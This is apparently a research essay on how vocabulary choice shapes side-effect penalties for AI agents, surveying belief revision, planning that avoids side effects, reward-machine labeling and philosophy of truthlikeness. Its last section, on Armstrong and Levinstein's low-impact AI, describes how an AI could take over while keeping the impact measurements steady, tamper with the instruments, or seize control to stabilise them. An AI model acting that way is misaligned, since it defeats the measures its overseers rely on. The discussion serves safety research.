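Logicians met this problem in belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, treats flipping one atomic proposition as the smallest possible change and counts all flips equally to avoid favoring any proposition. In this revision by smallest change count, the reasoner starts with the situations that the old beliefs leave open. If none agrees with the new information, the reasoner adds all situations one flip away, then those two flips away, and so on until at least one agrees. The new beliefs leave open only the situations that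 agree at that point.

Suppose a reasoner believes that the agent is not at the goal and the vase is intact, and then learns that the agent is at the goal. With vocabulary A, the vase is intact in the nearest situation consistent with this new information, so the reasoner still believes it is intact. With vocabulary B, the vase is broken in the nearest such situation, so the reasoner concludes that it broke.

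This happens even though Dalal requires that revision not depend on syntax. Logically equivalent descriptions must lead to equivalent results, so it makes no difference whether a database stores "a and b" as one formula or two. But this requirement applies only within one list of atomic propositions. Dalal also asks for fairness, one form of which is that the result should not depend on how the propositions are named. The change count satisfies this too. But m is not another name for v, so neither requirement rules out the disagreement between A and B.

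In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind call the missing property language independence and warn against confusing it with independence from syntax. They define it as robustness to translating the symbols of the language, and they study several restricted families of translations. Some revision methods that meet the usual standards of rationality lack even the most basic nontrivial form of it. Methods based on the change count have that basic form, but they are less robust than methods based on the "drastic" distance, which is 0 between identical situations and 1 between any two different ones.

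The drastic distance works like a flat penalty on any change, and it has the same defect. A reasoner who uses it and learns that the agent is at the goal no longer has any opinion about whether the vase is broken, because both possibilities are equally near to what the reasoner believed before. Marquis and Schwind's ranking therefore matches the permutation result, in that the distance that draws fewer distinctions is more robust to translation.

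The effect of added propositions on the count depends on whether they can vary freely. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove in *Modelling Belief-Revision Functions at Extended Languages* that if the new propositions are logically independent of the old ones, the extension cannot produce a ranking of the original situations that differs in kind from Dalal's, because the nearest version of each situation leaves the additions unchanged. If constraints tie the new propositions to the old ones, an extension can produce any ranking that puts the situations already believed possible first. For p original propositions, 2^p − 3 + p additions are always enough, so a vocabulary of two propositions needs at most three.

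The second result carries over directly to the vase. If we add to vocabulary A two propositions that are both true except when the agent is at the goal with the vase whole, the penalty for arriving with the vase whole becomes 3. The penalty for arriving with it broken is still 2, even though v is still on the list. The first result carries over only in part. Adding a label for an unrelated lamp doesn't change the penalty for breaking the vase if the agent can leave the lamp as it was. But the agent may have no route that does this, whereas a reasoner can always imagine a situation in which the lamp is unchanged.

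In Dalal's application of his method to fault diagnosis, the result depends on how the device's components are listed. If a fault in component b would explain the device's behavior, and so would faults in c, d and e together, the method reports only the fault in b because it involves the fewest abnormal components. If an engineer had listed b as four parts that fail together, the method would report the faults in c, d and e instead. Dalal left it to later work to let some propositions be revised more easily than others, and acknowledged that this would relax fairness.

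Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999) instead start from an arbitrary distance between situations and define the revised beliefs by the situations closest to the old beliefs. A designer could likewise specify a distance between states directly for an agent, and re-encoding the states would not affect it. But the designer would have to decide how much each difference matters.

The problem is in one respect more serious for an agent than for a reasoner, because a reasoner who wrongly concludes that the vase is broken can go and look, while an agent with vocabulary B actually breaks it.

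### Probability and the choice of language

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, study the same difficulty for probabilities. Their main example is maximum entropy, a method that picks the most even distribution compatible with what the reasoner knows. If the language has only the proposition "the object is colorful", and the reasoner knows nothing about the object, the method gives that proposition probability 1/2. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means at least one of these, seven of the eight combinations of truth values make the object colorful, so the probability is 7/8.

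A second example has no such obvious splitting. Suppose half of all birds fly. With the propositions "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives "bird" a probability of 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird", only three combinations are possible, since a flying bird must be a bird. Each combination gets 1/3, so "bird", which is true in two of them, gets 2/3.

Halpern and Koller show that this problem affects inference methods in general, not only maximum entropy, which critics had long faulted for it. They call a shift from one representation to another faithful if it preserves which events imply which others. An inference method is representation independent if it gives corresponding answers before and after every faithful shift. They prove that when such a method starts only from facts known for certain, it can conclude almost nothing beyond what logic implies. If those facts neither imply an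 event nor rule it out, the method can conclude at most that the event's probability lies between 0 and 1.

They argue by contradiction. Suppose a method with no information gives "colorful" some probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Now describe the object with four mutually exclusive alternatives: red, blue, green and colorless. One faithful shift maps "colorful" to "red", so "red" must also have probability α, and similar shifts give α to "blue" and to "green". The probability of "red or blue or green" is then 3α. But another faithful shift maps "colorful" to "red or blue or green", so that probability must also be α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

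Halpern and Koller also prove that a representation-independent method cannot assume by default that unrelated things are independent. Some representation-independent methods do go beyond logic, but Halpern and Koller do not find them interesting. One such method infers that an event's probability is at least 1/3 whenever the only information given is that it is at least 1/4, and otherwise adds nothing to what follows logically.

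The theorems don't prove anything about change counts. They concern probabilities, and they rely on shifts that can split one state into several, while the permutation argument only swaps labels between states. But the two results have the same form, since in both, requiring the same answer under every re-encoding leaves a rule with almost no content. The color example also resembles the synonyms, since in both cases describing one thing more finely increases its share of a count.

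Halpern and Koller propose a weaker requirement. A method should give the same answers under shifts between reasonable representations, such as from "colorful" to "red or blue or green", but need not do so under a shift that turns "red" into "sparrow". They show how to build methods that are invariant under a chosen class of shifts. For the vase, the corresponding step is to set the penalties once in vocabulary A and translate them into any other vocabulary. An agent with vocabulary B would then be penalized for changing whether g and m agree, and would leave the vase intact. The penalty would no longer depend on the agent's vocabulary, but it would still depend on someone's choice of A.

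Halpern and Koller accept that a choice of language expresses the designer's bias about the world, and that drawing conclusions beyond what logic entails requires some bias. But they are reluctant to let the language settle everything. Suppose two agents have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but have not yet observed anything. It would be odd if they already disagreed about the distance to a tree, and odder still if swapping sensors made them swap opinions. Two robots heading for the same goal, one using vocabulary A and the other vocabulary B, would be in a similar position. They have the same information about the vase's worth, yet with a large enough λ one goes around it and the other breaks it.

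## The case for adding propositions

The two robots with vocabularies A and B assign different penalties to a broken vase, but each has a label that depends on the vase. With such a label, a program can compare the state before a plan with the state the plan leads to, and detect the breakage before the robot moves, even if nobody thought of vases when setting the task. The strongest argument for adding propositions is that software can find, and try to avoid, any side effect that the vocabulary can express.

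Klassen and colleagues developed this idea for classical planning, in which a program searches a known model for a sequence of actions instead of learning by trial and error. They expect general-purpose models with large vocabularies to expose many side effects that hand-built models cannot represent.

### Counting changes in a plan

They use a planning language called STRIPS. A state is the set of propositions, called fluents, that are true in it, and any fluent not in the set is false. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of fluents it makes true and a list it makes false. All other fluents keep their values. The goal is a set of fluents that must be true when the plan is finished.

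A fluent side effect is a difference between a fluent's initial and final values that the goal does not specify. A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with the fewest possible fluent side effects. Their number is the change count from earlier, with the initial state as the baseline and only the final state compared with it.

The five-column vase grid needs eleven fluents, one for the agent's presence in each of the ten cells and one for the vase being intact. The goal is "agent in the lower right cell". Any plan that reaches the goal makes "agent in the lower left cell" false, which is one fluent side effect. The cells along the way don't count, because the agent has left them by the end. The direct path also makes "the vase is intact" false, so it has two side effects. The detour has only the unavoidable one and is fluent-preserving.

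The definition treats harm and benefit alike, so sweeping up dust counts as much as breaking the vase. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could give some fluents more weight, but that requires knowledge of the domain.

### Turning the count into a cost

Many existing planners can minimize the total cost of a plan's actions, but they do not count the fluents that the plan changes. Klassen and colleagues therefore rewrite ("compile") the planning problem so that its lowest-cost plans correspond to the fluent-preserving plans of the original problem. They adapt a technique by Keyder and Geffner (2009) for goals that a plan may leave unmet by incurring a penalty.

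1. Every original action remains, at no cost, but is available only until the plan executes a new action called "end".
2. The action "end" requires the original goal to be true. After it, no action can change any of the original fluents.
3. Each fluent outside the goal gets two bookkeeping actions. One is free and requires the fluent to have its starting value. The other costs 1 and requires the fluent to have changed. Both make a new fluent true, which records that the plan has accounted for this one.
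4. The new goal is that the plan has executed "end" and accounted for every fluent outside the original goal.

In the vase grid, the compiled plans for the detour and the direct path each contain "end" and ten bookkeeping actions. The detour takes six moves and has one bookkeeping action that costs 1, while the direct path takes four moves and has two that cost 1 each. The other bookkeeping actions cost 0. A planner that minimizes cost returns the detour.

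Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that this works in general. A compiled plan must account for every fluent to reach the new goal, and it cannot use the free action for a changed fluent because that action's precondition fails. The minimum cost of a compiled plan is therefore the fewest fluent side effects any plan can have while reaching the original goal. The order of the bookkeeping actions doesn't affect the cost, but allowing different orders gives the planner many equivalent plans to search through, so Klassen and colleagues fix one order in their experiments.

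Because the original actions have zero cost, the planner would take a detour of a thousand moves to avoid changing one fluent. This makes the method stricter than a soft frame clause with a moderate λ, but it doesn't help with things that have no label. In the earlier example of the door and the flower bed, if only the door has a label, the route across the flowers and the long harmless route have the same cost, so the planner may return either.

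### What the count achieved in experiments

Klassen and colleagues compared fluent-preserving plans with plans that protect what other agents can do. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal from the starting state but cannot reach it after the plan is carried out. Given a weighted list of such goals, a goal-preserving plan minimizes the total weight of the goals it blocks. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will want that goal, the plan minimizes the probability of blocking the goal that agent wants.

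A plan has a policy side effect if it stops another agent's particular way of reaching a goal from working, even if the agent could still reach the goal another way. A policy-preserving plan minimizes the total weight of these failures. Blocking a goal also blocks every policy that would have reached it.

In the compilation for goals, the plan saves a copy of the state once the acting agent is done. For each listed goal, it then restores the copy and lets the relevant agent try to reach that goal. The plan incurs a penalty equal to the goal's weight only if the agent fails. The compilation for policies works backward from the goal through the other agent's plan to find the conditions under which the remaining steps would still succeed. The compiled plan incurs a penalty only if none of these conditions holds.

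In one test domain, called Canadian wildlife, a robot truck must drive to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither animal can enter an oily cell. The truck can clean at most three cells. If it drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks all three animal goals.

The other domains adapt standard problems from the International Planning Competition. In zenotravel, aircraft transport people; in floortile, robots paint patterns on a floor; and in storage, hoists move crates into depots. Klassen and colleagues treated each aircraft, robot and hoist as a separate agent that could get in the others' way. They used the planner LM-Cut for every kind of plan except the goal-preserving ones, for which they used LAMA because the compilation needs actions with conditional effects.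 They set all weights to 1.

The table shows how many fluents change under standard and fluent-preserving planning. It also shows how many goals and policies are blocked under those two methods and under the method designed to protect goals and policies.

| Problem | Changed fluents: standard / fluent-preserving | Blocked goals: standard / fluent-preserving / goal-preserving | Blocked policies: standard / fluent-preserving / policy-preserving |
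|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 / 13 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| Zenotravel-a | 7 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 / 3 |
| Zenotravel-b | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 0 |
| Zenotravel-c | 5 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Floortile-a | 6 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| Floortile-b | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| Floortile-c | 5 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 5 / 1 |
| Storage-a | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 0 |
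| Storage-b | 8 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Storage-c | 14 / 10 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 3 |

Fluent-preserving planning lowers the total number of changed fluents across the ten problems from 77 to 50, but changing fewer fluents does not reliably block fewer goals. In the wildlife domain, the number of changed fluents falls from 17 to 13 while all three animal goals remain blocked. Every oily cell adds 1 to the count, so minimizing the count does not favor cleaning the cells on the animals' paths over any others. Goal-preserving planning leaves only one of the three goals blocked. In floortile-a, fluent-preserving planning cuts the changed fluents from 6 to 2 but blocks a goal that the standard plan left open.

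The evidence on blocked goals is thin. Neither standard nor fluent-preserving planning blocks any goal in six of the ten problems, so only the other four can show a difference. Fluent-preserving planning blocks fewer goals in two of these (floortile-c and storage-c), more in one, and the same number in the fourth (wildlife). Klassen and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and warn that the modest benefit of fluent-preserving plans to other agents may be anecdotal.

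None of this is an argument against adding propositions, because the goal-preserving planner uses the same fluents. It can keep a path open for the beaver only because the model has fluents for oil and requires a cell to be clean before an animal may enter. Without those fluents, every animal goal would look reachable, and the planner would send the truck straight to the factory. The weakness lies in penalizing every change equally, which is one reason to measure lost options instead.

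### The cost of irrelevant words

To test how the methods scale, Klassen and colleagues made two larger versions of storage-c. Every object other than the agents has one duplicate in the first version and two in the second. The task doesn't need any of the duplicates. The number of side effects stays the same under every method, but the times (in seconds) change.

| Version of storage-c | Standard planning | Compilation for fluent-preserving planning | Fluent-preserving planning | Goal-preserving planning |
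|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original objects | 0.4 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| Objects duplicated | 0.4 | 10.2 | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Objects triplicated | 0.4 | 49.8 | 163.5 | 53.7 |

Planning for the task alone takes no longer with the extra objects. But with three copies of everything, fluent-preserving planning takes about 23 times as long as with one, and compiling the problem takes about 55 times as long. Part of the increase comes from the number of propositions, which can grow faster than the number of objects. For example, if there is a proposition for each crate being in each area, tripling both crates and areas gives nine times as many of these propositions, and each needs its own pair of bookkeeping actions.

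Some of the slowdown may be avoidable. The program writes out every action for every combination of objects before it compiles the problem. Klassen and colleagues call this approach naive and suggest compiling the general form of the actions directly. But the argument for adding propositions depends on including things that nobody has connected with the task, and in this experiment those were the things that made planning slow.

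### Learned models and the missing word

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually design planning models by hand for specific tasks, and that these models often lack the symbols needed to represent many side effects. In their position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise see both a risk and an opportunity in having programs learn the models from data.

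The risk is that incomplete goals become more common. Someone who writes the model and the goal together has to think about the part of the world being modeled, and usually knows every proposition in the model. Someone who only writes a goal for a learned model may know neither. The position paper describes six ways in which this person's goal, or the resulting plan, can go wrong:

- The person doesn't realize that the side effect is possible, and so never mentions vases.
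- The person misunderstands what a proposition refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
- The person doesn't know that the model contains the relevant proposition.
- The model has no proposition for the side effect.
- The model wrongly predicts that the side effect cannot happen.
- The person expects the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

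A learned model may have a much larger vocabulary than any one task requires. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in their talk on *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that, with the extra vocabulary, software could recognize a side effect before executing the plan. It could then avoid the side effect on its own, for example by minimizing the number of fluents the plan changes, or ask a person whether the change matters.

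Counting changed fluents works well when a person forgets to mention vases, doesn't know the model has a proposition for them, or relies on common sense. In all three cases the proposition exists, and the program counts changes to it even though the person didn't name it. If the person misunderstands a proposition, the count may still protect the right thing, because it uses the model's definition of "small" rather than the person's. But counting fails if the model wrongly predicts that a vase will survive a collision, because there is then no predicted change to count.

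The most serious case is when the formal vocabulary has no proposition for the damage, because even a person who foresees the damage cannot forbid it directly. The program is limited to the same vocabulary. Klassen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their planning methods, which need a representation rich enough to tell whether a vase is broken.

The claim that software can avoid whatever the vocabulary expresses therefore depends on where the vocabulary comes from. The position paper leaves this problem to the people who build model-learning algorithms. It asks for algorithms that learn more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires. If a program invents its own vocabulary from images, that vocabulary should be rich enough to describe side effects as well as goals. The experiments cannot show whether this is feasible, because Klassen and colleagues wrote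 the relevant fluents into their domains by hand.

### Learning labels from the task

Since then, several groups have worked on getting labels for reward machines without writing a labeling function by hand. Their methods could make a large vocabulary of propositions much easier to build, if they also supply propositions about things the task specification does not name.

Work from 2024 mostly improved how well agents detect propositions that someone had already chosen. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) give the agent one unreliable sensor for each proposition on a fixed list and learn a reward machine from the readings. One test environment, an office building, has a proposition for decorations because the robot's tasks require avoiding them. The agent would have no sensor for an ornament that no task mentioned.

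In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to estimate the truth of given propositions, or the state of the reward machine, from 2,000 labeled episodes per environment. For a robot that must clean a kitchen, the propositions are that the dishes are clean, the stove is wiped and the trash is empty. They also had GPT-4o label images of a road with a traffic light, without training it to do so, and found it nearly as effective as their own trained model. GPT-4o could presumably recognize a broken vase too, but they asked it only about the task.

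Newer work also tries to learn the labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts without knowing the reward machine or the labeling function, and looks for a function that assigns each state a proposition used by the machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* states the usual standard for an adequate labeling function, which is that the labels must preserve enough information to determine the reward and whether the task has ended. If the reward ignores the vase, a labeling function that gives whole and broken vases the same label meets this standard.

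### Machines that read the state directly

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labeling function. They object that it must be general enough for many tasks yet specific enough for each one, so users have to keep extending it or foresee every task. In a symbolic reward machine, each transition has a formula over the environment's state variables, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3", and the machine takes the transition when the current state satisfies the formula.

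Suppose the state includes a variable w that is 1 when a vase is whole and 0 when it is broken. A designer can then write a transition for w < 1/2 that leads to a machine state with no further reward. This needs no separate label, but the designer still has to think of w, as with the formulas of Olivieri and colleagues.

Krug and Neider's learning algorithm, LSRM, also writes the formulas. It starts with a single-state machine, trains the agent, and compares the rewards the machine predicts with those the environment gives. When they differ, it stores the run as a counterexample. A constraint solver then looks for a machine with as few states as possible that predicts the correct rewards on all stored runs, and training starts again. The version that needs no formulas from the user builds each formula from templates that set a lower and an upper bound for every state variable.

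The vase variable w would therefore appear in the templates even though nobody asked for it, but only the rewards determine its bounds. If the agent has so far always broken the vase on its way to the goal, the solver may choose a formula that rewards arrival only when w is below 1/2, since this fits every stored run. Once the agent arrives with the vase intact and still gets the reward, that run becomes a counterexample and the solver must drop the restriction.

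Krug and Neider prove that if the agent keeps encountering every possible run, and the templates can express the true formulas, the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the environment on every run that can occur. In their tests, LSRM learned optimal policies in a grid-based office, and good but not optimal ones in a continuous version of the office and in a task that involved driving a car between two hills. The proof implies that if the environment's reward does not depend on the vase, successful learning produces a machine whose rewards do not depend on it either.

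### Words from a language model

The most direct way to obtain new propositions is to ask a language model for them. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model descriptions of the scene and several tasks, and has it write the propositions and then a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then determines when each proposition is true in recorded episodes. Both steps use the same model, Gemma-4-31B.

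Agents trained on the visual labels, with a reference set of propositions and machines written by experts, succeeded in at least 95% of episodes on every task in a simple grid world. On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, the success rates ranged from 53% to 98%. In separate tests, the language model's propositions could express every reference proposition that the tasks required.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tell the language model to include only propositions that are "necessary for representing the tasks". The model followed this instruction closely, and all but one of the 173 propositions it wrote appeared in at least one of the resulting reward machines. When a task prohibits something, such as picking up a box, the vocabulary covers boxes. But a vase that appeared in the scene description and not in any task would get no proposition.

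A designer could easily lift this restriction. The same prompt could ask for propositions about everything in the scene that a person might not want changed, and a frame clause could then cover all of them. This may be the most promising current way to add propositions, because a language model may name objects, such as vases, that the designer overlooks. Parac, Ardon and colleagues do not test this approach, and their figures suggest that it would take a lot of computing. Their method queries the vision-language model separately about each object in every episode. For six objects and about 5,000 episodes in a 3D room, this took about 125 hours on a graphics processor. At the same rate, sixty objects would take about 1,250 hours.

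Adding propositions also makes a reward machine harder to learn from examples. *FORM* (2025), which learns reward machines in a richer logic, notes that the standard approach quickly becomes infeasible as the number of propositions grows. A designer could reduce this problem by learning the machine from the task's propositions alone and adding the frame clause afterwards.

Labeling errors matter more for a long frame clause than for a short task. Suppose a hard clause compares the final labels with known starting values, and the labeler mislabels each proposition independently with probability 0.02. With 5 propositions, the chance of at least one error is about 10%. With 50, it is about 64%, so the clause would usually fail even if the agent had changed nothing.

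Random errors affect a soft clause much less. If the clause counts changes among k propositions, c of them have really changed, and the labeler mislabels each with probability ε, the expected measured count is kε + c(1 − 2ε). The term kε is the same whatever the agent does. With ε = 0.02, the expected penalty for breaking the vase is only 4% lower than it would be with perfect labels, however many other propositions the vocabulary has.

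This calculation assumes the errors are random, but some errors in the experiments by Parac, Ardon and colleagues depended on what was in the picture. The vision-language model was least reliable at detecting a closed drawer and a closed window. The one robot-arm task that required detecting both succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with correct ones. If a labeler regularly mistakes a cracked vase for a whole one, the agent receives almost no penalty for cracking it, even though the vase has its own proposition.

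## The case for finding the right variables

A larger vocabulary lets a program detect more changes, but the penalty for each change still depends on which propositions the designer chose. One response is that this choice isn't arbitrary. The designer could use an encoding like m ("g and v have the same truth value"), but v seems to pick out a real feature of the room and m does not. If a vocabulary contained only real features, a frame clause over it might penalize changes sensibly. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1970s about whether anything supports this intuition about real features.

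### Minnesotan weather

The argument began with the question of how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. In 1974 Pavel Tichý proposed, for simple cases, counting how many basic facts each theory gets wrong. This is the same method as the change count, with the truth as the baseline. David Miller objected that year that the count depends on the language used to state the theories. His example is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness.

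Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, but a theory says it is not hot, rainy and windy. Described in terms of heat, rain and wind, the theory makes one error, about the heat. Miller defines two new conditions. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "Arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. Described in terms of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, the same theory makes three errors. It is wrong about the heat, and because it combines a lack of heat with rain and wind, it also implies that the weather is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, when it is both.

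| Theory | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Same theory in the new terms | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The theory that was closest to the truth is now the furthest from it. The use of "exactly when" in defining the new terms is no reason to dismiss them, because a speaker of the second language can define "rainy" the same way, as "hot exactly when Minnesotan". There is therefore no logical reason to prefer one language over the other.

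The example also applies to an agent that controls the weather. Suppose its task is to cool the town, with "hot" exempt from the frame clause and a penalty of λ for every other change. In the first vocabulary, cooling the town and leaving the rain and wind alone incurs no penalty, while also stopping both incurs a penalty of 2λ. In the second vocabulary the penalties are reversed, so the agent has a reason to stop the rain and the wind.

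### Fridgeons

Jerry Fodor made a related point about the frame problem in 1987. Programs that reason about actions usually assume that most things stay as they are. Fodor objected that some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change a great deal. More sharply, he asked what "most things" refers to. He called a particle a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his refrigerator is on at that time, so switching the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program can represent this effect concisely, so the difficulty isn't logical. The assumption that little changes is justified only for the right predicates, and Fodor wanted to know what makes them right.

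Fridgeons are an extreme case of synonyms for a frame clause. A particle is a fridgeon whenever the refrigerator is on. Suppose the vocabulary contains v (the vase is intact) and, for each of a million particles, a proposition that it is a fridgeon. With λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for breaking the vase and 50,000 for switching off the refrigerator, which changes all million fridgeon propositions.

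A designer can fix this particular problem without any metaphysics. The million propositions always agree, so a program could detect that and keep only one, which reduces the penalty to 0.05. Removing duplicates does not answer Miller's argument. Hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can vary independently, just as hot, rainy and windy can, so neither list contains a redundant item.

### Joints in nature

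The boldest reply is that some properties are basic and the rest are constructed from them. The philosopher David Lewis called the basic ones "natural" or "elite". He held that naturalness comes in degrees, and that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. David Armstrong left the question of which properties are genuine to mature science, and expected the answer to come from fundamental physics.

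Lewis's ranking helps a designer by placing v above m. Any definition of "the vase is intact" in the terms of physics would be very long, but the obvious definition of m is longer still, because it contains that definition and one of "the agent is at the goal". However, mass and charge are at the top of the ranking. Nobody cares about those for their own sake, and a frame clause over the position of every particle has its own problems. The designer wants properties at the level of vases, and has to say how far down the ranking to go.

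It is also unclear how anyone would know which variables are real. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If hot, rainy and windy are the real variables, we can conclude that "not hot, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, windy", since the two differ only about the rain. If we don't know which variables are real, we can't conclude this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there may be evidence about which properties are genuine, such as whether they enter into causal relations. We could then weight the distances in each candidate language by the probability that it is the right one.

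The same weighting works for a frame clause. On the five-column grid, let p be the designer's probability that vocabulary A, with v, is the right one, and 1 − p the probability of vocabulary B, with m. The expected penalty is pλ for arriving with the vase broken and (1 − p)λ for arriving with it whole. The agent goes round the vase when λ(2p − 1) exceeds 0.1247. At p = 0.9 this requires λ above about 0.156, only a little more than the 0.1247 required at p = 1. At p = 0.5 or below, no λ is enough. So the designer needs only some reason to think v is a better candidate than m, not a finished theory of natural properties.

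I don't expect causal evidence to settle every case, though. In Fourman's example of two switches and a light, all three take part in ordinary causal relations. Whether the frame clause should list the second switch or the light depends on what the owner wants.

### Distance relative to a scheme

Tichý himself gave a different reply, which Graham Oddie developed. Tichý denied that the two languages describe the same possibilities. In the first language, "hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbors because they differ in one respect. Their supposed translations differ in three, so they are not neighbors. If a possibility's identity depends partly on its neighbors, at least one of the translations must be wrong, and Miller has not shown that one theory has two distances from the truth.

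Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller’s Translation Invariance Demand)*, accepts that a theory's distance from the truth is relative to a conceptual system and sees no harm in it. If two people measure the same length, one in meters and one in yards, they get different numbers and must convert to one unit before comparing. Likewise, theories must be restated in the basic concepts of one system before anyone counts their errors. He adds that no system is privileged.

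The comparison with units is weaker than it looks, because Miller's redescription reverses which of two things is nearer, and converting meters to yards never does. Miller (2008) wrote *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* to correct what he saw as misunderstandings in Raclavský's paper. By Raclavský's account, Miller also complained that the approach gives no guidance when scientists reformulate a theory with new primitive terms.

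Raclavský replied in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller's Argument* that the comparison with units was only meant to show that the units must be stated. His main objection, which Tichý had already made in 1978, is that Miller equivocates. If "Minnesotan" is a defined term, we must replace it with its definition before counting, and the order of the theories never changes. If it is a basic term, independent of "rainy", we have no definition to translate it with.

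Miller and Miloš Taliga responded in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2008) with an example from mathematics. A theory of order can start from "less than" or from "less than or equal to", and the choice makes no important difference.

Raclavský's advice is sound for a designer, but it amounts to the remedy Halpern and Koller's work already suggested, and it leaves open which vocabulary to start from. Miller is right that logic can't determine which one to choose.

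In another argument, Oddie generalized Miller's reasoning and found that it would also discredit the notions of change, sameness of state and confirmation. He concluded that the reasoning must contain a mistake. For change, which bears directly on side effects, this conclusion seems too quick. As long as each state has its own label, only the amount of change depends on the encoding, and a designer can accept that without giving up the notion of change.

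### Billions of measurements

One approach in AI safety avoids having to choose the right variables by using an enormous number of varied ones. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) give an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R measures impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world possible, they send the start signal through a noisy channel that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means that the signal gets through, and ¬X means that it is blocked.

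No two of these worlds match atom for atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein group worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on a long list of measurements. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these. One formula they suggest for the penalty is

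R = max over cells of |P(cell given X) − P(cell given ¬X)|.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" argues that large impacts should show up because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of the measurements, and it would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. The number of possible combinations of measured values also grows exponentially with the number of measurements, which should make loopholes harder to find. The measurements don't need careful definitions. A stock exchange's "closing numbers" can mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist. The designer only has to leave out variables tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

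This penalty depends on the cells, not on their names or the number of changed propositions, so replacing v with m doesn't affect it. But it can miss large effects when many measurements are unpredictable. Suppose 20 measurements each behave like a fair coin, and an AI forces 10 of them to come up heads. Every cell has a probability of about one in a million without the AI and at most one in 1,024 with it, so R is below 0.001 even though the AI controls half the measurements. If there were only one coin, forcing it to heads would give R = 0.5. Half the sum of the absolute differences over all cells is a better measure, because it is about 0.999 in the 20-coin case and adding measurements can never lower it. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as an example and allowed for softer versions.

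The vase is a harder case for them. Breaking it has no predictable effect on the air pressure in Dhaka, so the penalty doesn't count the damage unless the vase is on the list. If it is, and the vase would otherwise certainly have survived, the summed version reaches its ceiling of 1 as soon as the AI is certain to break it, and then can't rise for anything worse. Armstrong and Levinstein designed the measure to detect an AI that transforms the world. A varied list helps with that because transformations spread, while small local damage usually doesn't.

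The list may fail even for large impacts. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong grants that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping GDP and the number of cat pictures viewed about the same, or tamper with the instruments. He also grants that the measurements may group very different worlds together and separate nearly identical ones. A commenter objected that a penalty over the whole world would give the AI a reason to seize control to hold the measurements steady. Another replied that the AI can always do nothing, so with a bounded reward it would avoid any scheme whose expected penalty exceeds the most reward the task can give.

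Later in the 2015 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein face the old problem of natural categories again when they consider letting an AI learn a concept of low impact in worlds where another AI is off and apply it in worlds where that AI is on. The concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits the first set of worlds perfectly. They would like to exclude such concepts but concede that they know no easy way to tell them from natural ones.

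### Natural abstractions

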